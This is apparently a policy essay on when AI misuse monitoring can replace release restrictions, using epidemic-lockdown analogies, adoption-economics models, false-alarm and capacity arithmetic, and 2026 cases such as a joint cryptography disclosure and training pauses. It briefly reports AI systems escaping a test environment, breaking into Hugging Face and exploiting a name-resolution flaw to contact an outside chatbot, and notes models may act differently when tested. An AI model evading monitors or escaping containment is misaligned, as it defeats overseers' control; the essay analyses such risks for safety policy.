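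Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, which they consider suitable for minor updates or models that pose little risk. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's internals and much more information about how the developer built and tested it. The highest gives full access, including the ability to train the model further, and they suggest it when a release decision depends on the result. This would include a decision to lift a restriction because monitoring has improved.

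More access also creates risks, because an evaluator who studies a classifier in detail learns how to get around it, and attackers could use those findings if they leaked. Developers also have to spend staff time supervising evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think that measures from other industries can handle most of these problems, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and a fixed contact person at the company. They also point out that evaluators sometimes overestimate a model's dangerous abilities, and that more time can correct these errors as well as underestimates.

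Even with full access, an evaluation may not predict real use, since models can behave differently when they recognise a test. An evaluation also becomes outdated as new attacks appear that aren't on its list. A developer could partly address this by letting evaluators send unannounced attacks through ordinary accounts after release, so that the staff who review alarms don't know which cases are tests.

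### Use outside the developer's sight

A developer can't monitor copies of a model that run on other people's computers. If u is the share of harmful attempts made with such copies, the share caught in time can't exceed 1 − u. If responders can handle only one uncaught attempt out of every hundred attempts, monitoring can replace the restriction only if u is below 1%. In the French epidemic model, testing could replace lockdown even if up to 30% of infections were undetectable.

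When a developer publishes a model's weights, u is close to 1 from the developer's point of view. Hosting companies can still see some of the use, because many customers pay them to run the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require these companies to secure the systems they control. They could also monitor requests, but an attacker can avoid this by running the model on rented or purchased computers.

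Theft has the same effect for whoever holds the stolen copy. A thief can also steal a model that the developer uses only internally, so a decision about release should count only the risk of theft that release adds, for instance by requiring the developer to run the model in more data centres.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is now fairly short. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. That estimate is more relevant to a restriction meant to prevent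 hacking. Both estimates come from benchmarks, and a model that matches another on a benchmark may still be worse at carrying out a real attack.

Attacks that would happen anyway with open-weight models should not count against the release of a monitored model, because withholding that model doesn't prevent them. In a hypothetical case with 20 successful attacks each month after a release, 12 of which would have happened anyway with an open-weight model, the release adds eight a month. Blaming the release for all 20 would greatly overstate what a restriction could prevent.

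The other 12 attacks still take up responders' capacity. If responders can handle 15 attacks a month and 12 happen anyway, they can handle only three more, so a release that adds eight exceeds the limit. The existing attacks therefore reduce K. As open-weight models improve, a release adds less harm, but there may also be less spare capacity to absorb it.

It is hard to estimate how many attacks would have happened anyway. Running a large open-weight model takes some skill and equipment, so an easy-to-use commercial product may attract people who would never have tried otherwise. A developer that wants to release its model also has an incentive to assume that attackers have a good alternative. Tests in which people of different skill levels attempt the same task with each model would be better evidence than the date an open-weight model reached a certain benchmark score.

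### False alarms

Harmful use is so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with a model, of which 1,000 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented but close to those in published tests. The monitor would raise about a million false alarms a day and 950 correct ones. If one person can check 200 alarms a day, the developer would need about 5,000 reviewers.

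Each reviewer would find about one harmful conversation every five days, among a thousand harmless ones. When harmful cases are this rare, people tend to click through without reading properly, so the real catch rate might be well below 95%. About one flag in a thousand would be correct, whereas in the French testing example one positive result in three was correct, even with only 0.05% of the population infected.

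Two published figures for classifiers fall on either side of the invented 0.1%. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3.8 million false alarms at a billion conversations a day. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.05% for a newer version, which would still produce 500,000. The newer system screens all traffic with a check that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

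The table shows what a second check or a restricted release could achieve in the invented example. The second check clears 99% of false alarms but wrongly dismisses 5% of real cases. The restricted release has a million conversations a day and a tenth as many harmful ones as the wider release.

| Arrangement | False alarms per day | Harmful conversations caught | Harmful conversations missed | Reviewers |
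|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release, one check | 1,000,000 | 950 | 50 | 5,000 |
| General release, two checks | 10,000 | about 900 | about 100 | 55 |
| Restricted release, one check | 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 6 |

The second check makes human review feasible, but it doubles the number of misses. A developer that announces a large fall in false alarms should therefore also report any change in the catch rate. The restricted release needs few reviewers and misses few cases, so lifting the restriction means monitoring requires more reviewers just when the developer has to rely on it more.

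A developer can also act on alarms without human review. A million false alarms a day would affect one conversation in a thousand, and most users would probably accept that if the only consequence were an answer from a weaker model. Closing a million accounts a day or reporting their owners to the police would be intolerable. The acceptable rate of false alarms therefore depends on the response, but the mildest responses also hinder attackers least.

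When there are more alerts than reviewers can check, the effect of monitoring depends on what happens to the unchecked cases. Under OpenAI's internal rule, staff pause an activity unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes. With too many alerts, such a rule would stop a lot of legitimate work and in effect bring back a restriction. Letting activity continue until someone confirms a problem keeps the service running but allows more harm.

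### How quickly defenders respond and repair

The capacity limit K depends on how many incidents responders can work on at once and how long each one takes. If a team needs five days per incident and can handle one at a time, it can deal with six in a month. Halving the time per incident raises K as much as doubling the number of teams. If incidents arrive faster than responders can handle them, unfinished cases pile up, much as they did for contact tracers past their tipping point.

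The Medicare breach gives one real example of these times. OpenAI sent its warning to an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. The cybersecurity team noticed it almost 36 hours later, during its daily check of the inbox. The team began examining the claim properly after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on the fifth day, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email, according to Information Age.

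Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre and had only one such warning from OpenAI to deal with. Smaller organisations would probably take longer, and so would a large one that received ten warnings in a week. The first day and a half could easily have been avoided if OpenAI had phoned, or if the two had agreed on an emergency contact beforehand. Confirming and repairing a flaw takes skilled people, and Rao and colleagues list difficulty hiring staff who understand AI among the obstacles to monitoring.

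Repairing a flaw can take much longer than confirming it, even when the software's maker has published a fix. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, such as those that let employees log in from home. The median repair took 32 days. If an AI model could turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours, attackers would have weeks to use it against many targets.

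Releases restricted to defenders, such as that of Claude Mythos, are meant to let them make repairs before attackers have the same tools. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the world is in a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. It wants governments and developers to equip defenders before the ability to attack becomes widely available.

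The argument depends on how quickly defenders can repair what they find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders with early access find 1,000 serious flaws a month and software maintainers repair 400. After three months, 1,800 known flaws remain unrepaired, and doubling the number of approved defenders would only add to them. An attacker could also steal the list of flaws and use it. OpenAI names underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades. AI can also write and test repairs, which may help more than finding further flaws, but each organisation still has to install them. A developer that cites early access as a reason for a wider release should therefore report how many repairs are in place as well as how many flaws its partners found.

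### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Some flaws take years to repair because they are in the mathematics that many systems share. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the cryptographic methods themselves, not in any one maker's software, so ordinary patches cannot remove them and organisations have to replace the affected methods.

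The US standards institute NIST has already published replacements, called post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers. According to the statement, the new findings do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to these standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Both companies are wealthy and know exactly what the problem is, yet they expect to need up to about seven months. Most other organisations will probably need longer.

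Until then, the companies are relying mainly on secrecy. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

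Monitoring alone would be a poor substitute for secrecy here. An attacker who obtained a working method could use it against many systems without querying a model again, so closing their account wouldn't stop them. Responders also couldn't repair the damage one victim at a time, because everyone still using the affected cryptography would be exposed at once. Until organisations have replaced that cryptography, defenders can absorb almost no successful attempts. Afterwards, the method would be far less useful and the case for restricting it much weaker.

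Secrecy also has limits. The statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a short time, which supports her view. Nobody can therefore assume that the secret will last until the slowest organisation has changed its systems.

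The testing revealed a dangerous ability while the developers could still limit access to it, which is the purpose of an evaluation before release. But outsiders can't check how well the rest of the process worked. Anthropic says the companies reported the weaknesses promptly, but the statement gives no dates, so nobody can compare this with the 83 days that Services Australia waited. The statement also doesn't name the affected algorithms, so other organisations can't tell which of their systems to replace first. If the weaknesses affect encryption, attackers may already have recorded encrypted messages that they could read later, and moving to new standards would not protect those messages.

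## What a delay in release buys

Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their cryptographic findings secret so that other organisations have time to change their systems. A delay like this is worthwhile only if something useful arrives before it ends. In an epidemic, governments usually hope that a vaccine will arrive in that time.

### Waiting for a vaccine

Charpentier and colleagues tested how the prospect of a vaccine changes the best lockdown. In three runs, a vaccine and a cure arrive together on a random day, after 100, 250 or 500 days on average. If the vaccine is likely to come early, the best lockdown is stronger and longer, because the government tries to postpone deaths until it arrives. If the expected wait is long enough, the best lockdown is much like the one without a vaccine.

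Charpentier and colleagues assume that the vaccine has the same chance of arriving each day. Postponing an infection by 100 days then has a probability of 1 − e^(−100/M) of preventing it, where M is the average wait for the vaccine in days. That probability is 63% if M is 100, 33% if it is 250 and 18% if it is 500. The same extra lockdown therefore prevents less than a third as many infections when the average wait is 500 days as when it is 100.

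A government that bets on an early vaccine can also lose. In the simulations, fewer people died at first under the stricter lockdown, but deaths rose more steeply towards the end. If the vaccine never comes, people endure a longer lockdown and most of the deaths still occur. Under the assumption that a vaccine has the same chance of arriving each day, a government that has waited 100 days without one should expect to wait another 100. But real vaccine trials give some warning of success or failure, so a government can revise its plan.

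### What could end the wait for AI

The closest counterpart to a vaccine for AI is repaired software. Repairs can take weeks for an ordinary flaw and much longer for a weakness in cryptography. Better filters could also make a release safe. Anthropic has paused new releases until it has them, but has given no date. Better alignment would help most when the danger comes from the model itself, but experts' estimates of when it will be good enough differ by years.

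The vaccine formula gives a rough estimate of the probability that a fix arrives during a six-week delay. The probability is 75% if a fix takes 30 days on average, 11% if it takes a year, and 1% if it takes ten years. A short delay can therefore help a lot with repairing known flaws but very little with solving a hard research problem.

Somebody also has to work on the fix during the delay, and the delay may affect how quickly they succeed. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that harms become harder to mitigate as a technology spreads, so holding it back makes a fix more likely in any given month. If the fix is a filter, a delay could instead slow progress, because developers learn from attacks on models that people can use.

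An AI fix may also not last. Immunity eventually ends an epidemic, but AI has no equivalent, because developers release stronger models every few months. Each new model can attract more attackers and make successful attempts more harmful, so responders can handle fewer successful attempts.

Suppose that a developer releases a new model every four months and that each one doubles the number of serious attempts. The developer needs six months to halve the share of attempts that its monitoring misses. After two years there are 64 times as many attempts and the monitoring misses a sixteenth of its former share, so four times as many get through. If the developer delays one release by two months, about a fifth fewer attempts get through with that model and each later one, but the number keeps growing as fast as before. To keep it constant, the developer would have to release a model every six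 months instead of every four. (All these numbers are invented.)

### When learning takes time

A related reason for delay, which economists have studied, is that nobody yet knows how harmful a technology will be. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's abilities.

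As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. A sector should switch to the new technology once its yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss, which is the chance of a disaster that year multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by the damage from being stuck. In one example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that had switched would then be stuck, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output.

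The table shows what their formula gives for these values. The last two columns give the share of sectors that should be using the new technology if it improves 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is disastrous | Sectors using it, 0.6 points faster | Sectors using it, 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
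| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

A technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its greater abilities would do more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is small compared with the technology's benefits, the faster-improving technology should instead spread faster.

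These adoption times depend on how long a disaster would take to become apparent, so they are not a forecast for AI. If that took two years on average instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 years in the slower case, instead of just over 40.

The argument for waiting depends on irreversibility. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss in the formula would be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse. Effective monitoring would be one way to prevent it.

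Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, and letting the other sectors choose freely. GPT-6 Astra's general release follows a similar principle by blocking advanced hacking tasks.

### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that, in the first of two periods, people can discover a harm only by using AI. The more they use it, the more likely they are to discover the harm before deciding what to do in the second period.

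As an invented example, suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 3. The planner values the second period at 90% of the first. The table shows what the planner should do in the first period, depending on the initial chance that AI is harmful. (The figures follow from the payoffs in the model, because two of the thresholds printed in the draft do not.)

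| Situation | Full release | Partial release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can learn anything | below 33% | never | above 33% |
| Use reveals harm, and release is reversible | below 49% | never | above 49% |
| Use reveals harm, and release is irreversible | below 21% | 21% to 37% | above 37% |

In the second row, the planner should release AI even at a 45% chance of harm. The expected damage in the first period exceeds the benefit, but the damage from a bad result lasts only one period, while a good result allows safe use afterwards. If the release is irreversible, a planner who would otherwise have released AI fully may hold some of it back, and one who would not have released it at all may release a little.

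Gans also considers the case where learning happens in a laboratory, which is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. Early use then reveals nothing extra, so if the release is irreversible, the planner may do better to wait for the laboratory's results.

For an AI model, it matters whether both the release and the harm can be reversed. A developer can close access to a hosted model within hours, but that won't undo a pandemic the model helped cause. Evaluations can show whether a model is able to help with a biological weapon, so there is little reason to release it to find out, but they can't show how many people will attempt fraud with it or how those people will adapt to the filters. Gans's argument for releasing early and watching closely is therefore much stronger for fraud, where banks can often refund victims and developers can close accounts.

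### Who should decide

A developer may believe its algorithm is safer than everyone else thinks. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study how a regulator should respond. In their model, the developer can first release the algorithm to a limited group, then decide whether to release it to everyone. A larger initial group is more likely to reveal any harm, but also suffers more from it.

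If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, making the developer pay for all the harm it causes is enough. If the developer is too optimistic, this fails because the developer does not expect to pay much. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, adjusted for the developer's optimism. But then developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their bill.

Under the best policy in the model, the regulator limits the size of the first release, then uses the results to approve a wider one or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The policy also works if a developer can never pay more than it earned from sales, which makes liability too weak to deter a catastrophe. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* gave liability a larger role, finding that mandatory tests combined with liability come close to the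 best outcome when tests are cheap.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example of such a first stage. However, their main result assumes that the developer can withdraw the algorithm before it does any further harm. They model an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator compares expected benefit with expected harm and either allows or forbids the release. This leaves out the value of waiting for better information, which is central to Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis. The policy also relies on the regulator estimating the harm better than the developer does, and regulators can overestimate or underestimate it.

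Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both ways of learning. They assume that the developer may know more than the regulator and that nobody can reverse an increase in scale. The best policy is then a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. No other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case. The regulator also has no reason to abandon this limit later, which makes it more credible than a promise to be strict. For example, a regulator could let a developer double its number of users only after each successful review of its monitoring.

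### Delaying training instead of release

Delaying the release of a finished model lets the developer test it and give defenders early access. But theft and accidents inside the company remain possible, and the developer can use the model to build the next one. Delaying training postpones all of this, along with the model's benefits. Monitoring customers can therefore make a release delay unnecessary, but it can't replace better security before training.

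Anthropic's delay from November to January is of the second kind. According to Rojas, the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and other projects. OpenAI's training pause in August was similar. It came after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and the company also shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

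*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

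Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks but did not stop its research. The delay can set its progress back by only a few days, because its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which the later run can use.

A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

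Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found similar effects on the arrival of superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, more than twice the waiting period in both cases. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because they used the same model. They also point out that Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two", far more than any of these waiting periods would achieve.

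The forecasts measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but the delay is also meant to give people time to improve safety before then. If 100 people spend six weeks on alignment and security, they do about 12 person-years of work. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell yet how much that work will achieve. A two-day delay used for good security work could be worth more than a two-month delay in which nothing else changes.

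### How long to slow down

Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great, but he thinks developers should go slowly enough to make the right choices. He proposes giving government the power to block the training and internal use of models as well as their release, with a defined procedure to guard against arbitrary decisions.

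Amodei also wants to keep existing liability rules. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that obeying safety laws should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough. Guerreiro and colleagues' model supports the second point if developers underestimate the risks.

Some critics doubt that testing and blocking would work. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement under great pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with official approval. Lifland agrees that disputed judgements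 are unavoidable but still wants governments to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh its own profits against the public's safety.

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. It also sees a case for starting within the United States, and its *How to pace the US frontier* discusses how.

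Both sides' proposals depend on how soon a fix will arrive, as in the vaccine experiment. Amodei's moderate delays could cover a large part of the wait if alignment needs another year or two, but very little if it needs ten. A distant vaccine weakens the case for lockdown because herd immunity would end the epidemic anyway, which is why the French government could relax. Without an equivalent for AI, a distant fix can instead justify a longer slowdown, as long as people can enforce it.

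OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits in training until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One limit would be based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so stronger models have lower values. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but prefer other measures. A developer could evade the limit, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so has a higher perplexity.

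### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Regulatory capture happens when leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and Guerreiro and colleagues also list it among the main risks of regulating AI. Anthropic could afford expensive tests and evaluators more easily than a small competitor could. The objection is a good reason to apply such rules only to the most capable models and to have someone other than the leading companies make the decisions, but it does not show that the models are safe.

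Trump's main concern is competition. Reuters reported in November 2026 that he accepted guardrails provided they do not leave the United States far behind China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that careful work at the companies will be enough for much stronger systems, even though safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

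The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restriction itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that restriction becomes harder to maintain as more developers learn to build powerful models, and that it concentrates AI in a few companies, so that a single failure can affect everyone. They also point out that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful, since the same persuasive email can serve advertising or fraud. They therefore favour resilience, which means strengthening defences outside the model, such as email filters and software security, so that society can withstand misuse.

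In the formula for independent misuse, resilience raises the capacity limit K. If responders can handle twice as many successful attacks, monitoring can miss twice as many without exceeding that limit. Resilience helps whichever model the attackers use, including open-weight ones. Gans adds that reducing the damage AI can do makes it less important to learn about the danger in advance.

Resilience is a weaker answer to harms that nobody can repair, because for those K stays at zero unless defenders can stop the attack itself. Resilience also takes time to build. The replacement of vulnerable cryptography, for instance, isn't finished. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts more against indefinite restrictions while defences stay the same than against a short delay in which defenders install the repairs.

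## Deciding whether monitoring may replace a restriction

Better monitoring catches more attempts in time, stronger defences let responders handle more of the rest, and a delay gives people time to improve both. Whoever approves a release has to decide whether these improvements are large enough. Suppose a developer has a model that is good at hacking and offers it only to approved customers. The developer now wants to release it to everyone and rely on monitoring to stop misuse. The numbers in this example are invented, but the same steps apply to other proposals.

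### Name the harm

Anyone proposing to replace a restriction with monitoring should first state which harm the restriction prevents, because the test depends on the kind of harm. If the harm spreads, monitoring has to help keep the reproduction number R below 1. If attackers act independently, the number of attempts that get through must not exceed the capacity limit K. If a single success would be an irreversible disaster, the decision-maker has to limit the probability that one occurs. A model that is good at hacking could raise all three problems, because somebody could use it to build a worm, criminals could use it for separate break-ins, and it could find a weakness in widely used cryptography.

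The decision-maker can apply the strictest test to the whole model or judge each harm separately. The strictest test is simpler, and it is safer if the developer can't reliably block individual tasks. Separate judgements let a developer release most of a model's abilities and block only the most dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly gives separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models. Separate judgements are probably better if tests show that the blocks hold, because under the strictest test, access for ordinary software repair would depend on the model's rarest danger.

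The example from here on concerns break-ins by independent attackers, whose damage the victims can repair.

### Estimate the four quantities

To estimate V, the number of attempts, the developer can start from its approved customers. If it finds 100 serious attempts a month among them, and the approval process prevents 95% of attempts, a general release would attract 100/0.05 = 2,000 a month. But nobody has measured the share that the process prevents. If it is 90%, V is 1,000, and if it is 98%, V is 5,000. The developer could instead count attempts on an earlier model that everyone can use. It then wouldn't have to guess how many attempts the approval process prevents, but the count is probably too low for a model that is more useful to attackers. Together, the two estimates give a first idea of the range for V.

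The catch rate q here is the share of attempts visible to monitoring that monitoring stops in time. Tests give an estimate of q before a release, and audits of real use give a later one that includes attackers who have adapted to the monitor. If the two estimates differ, the lower one is safer to use.

The undetectable share u includes everything the developer has chosen not to monitor. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external uses. "Most" could mean 60% or 99.9%, and a decision to lift a restriction can depend on a gap of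 one or two per cent. After a release, OpenAI also searches for misuse across several accounts, which can reveal an attack split between them. This lowers u only if OpenAI finds the attack before it does damage.

To estimate K, the decision-maker can ask responders how many incidents they could handle or look up how many they handled in their busiest month. The record is better evidence, although those incidents may have been easier to handle than attacks with a stronger model. K can't include staff whom an agency hopes to hire next year. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which proposes rules for governments to adopt, warns that response capacity and hardened infrastructure take years to build. K also has to exclude the capacity that existing attacks already use.

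The developer has most of the data but also an interest in the result, so someone else should check the estimates. In Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. A national cyber security agency probably knows more about K than the developer or the evaluator does.

### Calculate the restriction still needed

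All undetectable attempts get through, as does a share 1 − q of the others. With the undetectable share added, the condition for independent misuse becomes

V(1 − δ)[u + (1 − u)(1 − q)] ≤ K

The table gives the smallest restriction strength δ that meets it for V = 2,000 attempts a month.

| Share of visible attempts caught (q) | K = 20, u = 0 | K = 40, u = 0 | K = 20, u = 2% | K = 40, u = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
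| 95% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 98% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

If responders can handle 20 successful attempts a month and monitoring covers every attempt, the developer can release the model to everyone once the monitor catches 99% of attempts. If it catches only 98%, a restriction still has to prevent half of all attempts. If responders could handle 40 successful attempts a month, 98% would be enough, so doubling the number of responders has the same effect here as halving the monitor's misses. A better monitor is usually quicker to introduce, but more responders help against attacks with any model.

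Neither option helps much if the developer leaves part of the use unmonitored. With u = 2%, even a perfect monitor would miss 40 attempts a month, so half of the restriction has to stay when K is 20. The developer should then monitor more of the use before it tries to make the monitor more accurate.

The formula assumes that the restriction prevents the same share of undetectable attempts as of visible ones. That is reasonable for attacks split between accounts but wrong for attacks that use a stolen copy of the model, because limits on customers don't affect the thief. The decision-maker should count only the undetectable attempts that the release would add, and subtract from K those that would happen anyway.

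### Test the answer against pessimistic values

Suppose the developer's best estimates are V = 2,000, q = 99%, u = 0 and K = 20, which barely allow a general release. The next table replaces these estimates with pessimistic values, first one at a time and then all together.

| Pessimistic value | Successful attempts per month without restriction | Restriction needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
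| V = 4,000 | 40 | 0.50 |
| q = 97% | 60 | 0.67 |
| u = 2% | 60 | 0.66 |
| K = 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| All four | 198 | 0.95 |

Any one of these changes would rule out a general release. If each independently has a 10% chance of being true, there is a 34% chance that at least one is. A decision based only on the best estimates would therefore be wrong about one time in three.

A decision-maker who insists on the last row would keep the restriction at 0.95, the strength the developer attributes to its approval process. Hardly any proposal could pass this test, but it is reasonable if the harm is very severe or the errors are likely to occur together. For example, a popular new method of attack could both raise V and lower q. For damage that victims can repair, a more practical rule is that the release must stay within K even if any one estimate is wrong, which here requires a restriction of about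 0.67.

Even if every estimate is right, the number of attempts that get through varies from month to month. If the average is 20 and the attempts are independent, more than 20 get through in about 44% of months. Reducing this to one month in 20 requires an average of about 14, so monitoring without a restriction must catch 99.3% of attempts.

### Loosen in steps

A developer can't set δ to exactly 0.67, so it has to choose among the levels it can enforce. Suppose admitting only registered businesses prevents 80% of attempts and admitting anyone who proves their identity prevents 50%. Under the rule about single errors, the developer could then admit registered businesses but not yet individuals, although under the best estimates it could admit everyone.

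The first step also helps the developer decide whether to take the next one. If V = 2,000, the developer should expect about 400 attempts a month from registered businesses. If the monitor catches 600, either V is at least 3,000 or the restriction is weaker than the developer thought. The developer then needs new estimates before taking the next step.

Small steps limit the damage from a mistake, while large ones reveal problems sooner and deprive fewer legitimate users of the model. The time between steps depends on how long it takes to discover missed attempts. If each missed attempt has the same chance of being discovered every day, and discovery takes 60 days on average, the developer knows of only about a fifth of its misses at the end of a one-month step and about half at the end of a three-month step. A developer that wants to move faster should therefore look for ways to discover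 its misses sooner.

In the last step, a developer can release the model to everyone but still limit the most dangerous tasks to approved experts. OpenAI has separate programmes for such experts in cyber defence (Daybreak) and the life sciences (Rosalind), and counts them among its safeguards against attackers.

### Fix in advance what brings the restriction back

Before first relaxing the restriction, the developer should write down the conditions for restoring it, while there are no new customers to lose. Each condition needs a measurable trigger, a person responsible, a deadline and the level of access to return to.

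One possible trigger is the number of incidents that outsiders report before the developer notices them. At V = 2,000 and q = 99%, about 20 attempts a month get through. If outsiders report half of these, the developer should expect ten reports a month, and would get 16 or more by chance in only about one month in 20. If q fell to 98%, the developer would get 16 or more in 84% of months. A trigger of 16 would therefore detect a doubling of misses fairly reliably, with a false alarm every year or two. A lower trigger would detect smaller changes but cause more false alarms.

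An automatic trigger saves time and leaves less room for argument, but it can cut off many customers if the data is wrong. People can check the data before acting, but they may hesitate. One compromise is to return automatically to the previous level and let people decide within a few days whether to reopen.

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how long a decision can take. An OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. By the formula for response times, a developer that slow would stop just over a quarter of attacks that take an hour on average to do damage.

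OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it found the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. It could restart because it had fixed a specific flaw. Fixing the cause is also a better condition for restoring customer access than a month without incidents, since attackers may only have paused.

### If the harm is one irreversible disaster

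If each successful attempt also has a one in 10,000 chance of causing irreparable damage, K is effectively zero, and the decision depends on the annual probability of a disaster. With V = 2,000, there are 24,000 attempts a year.

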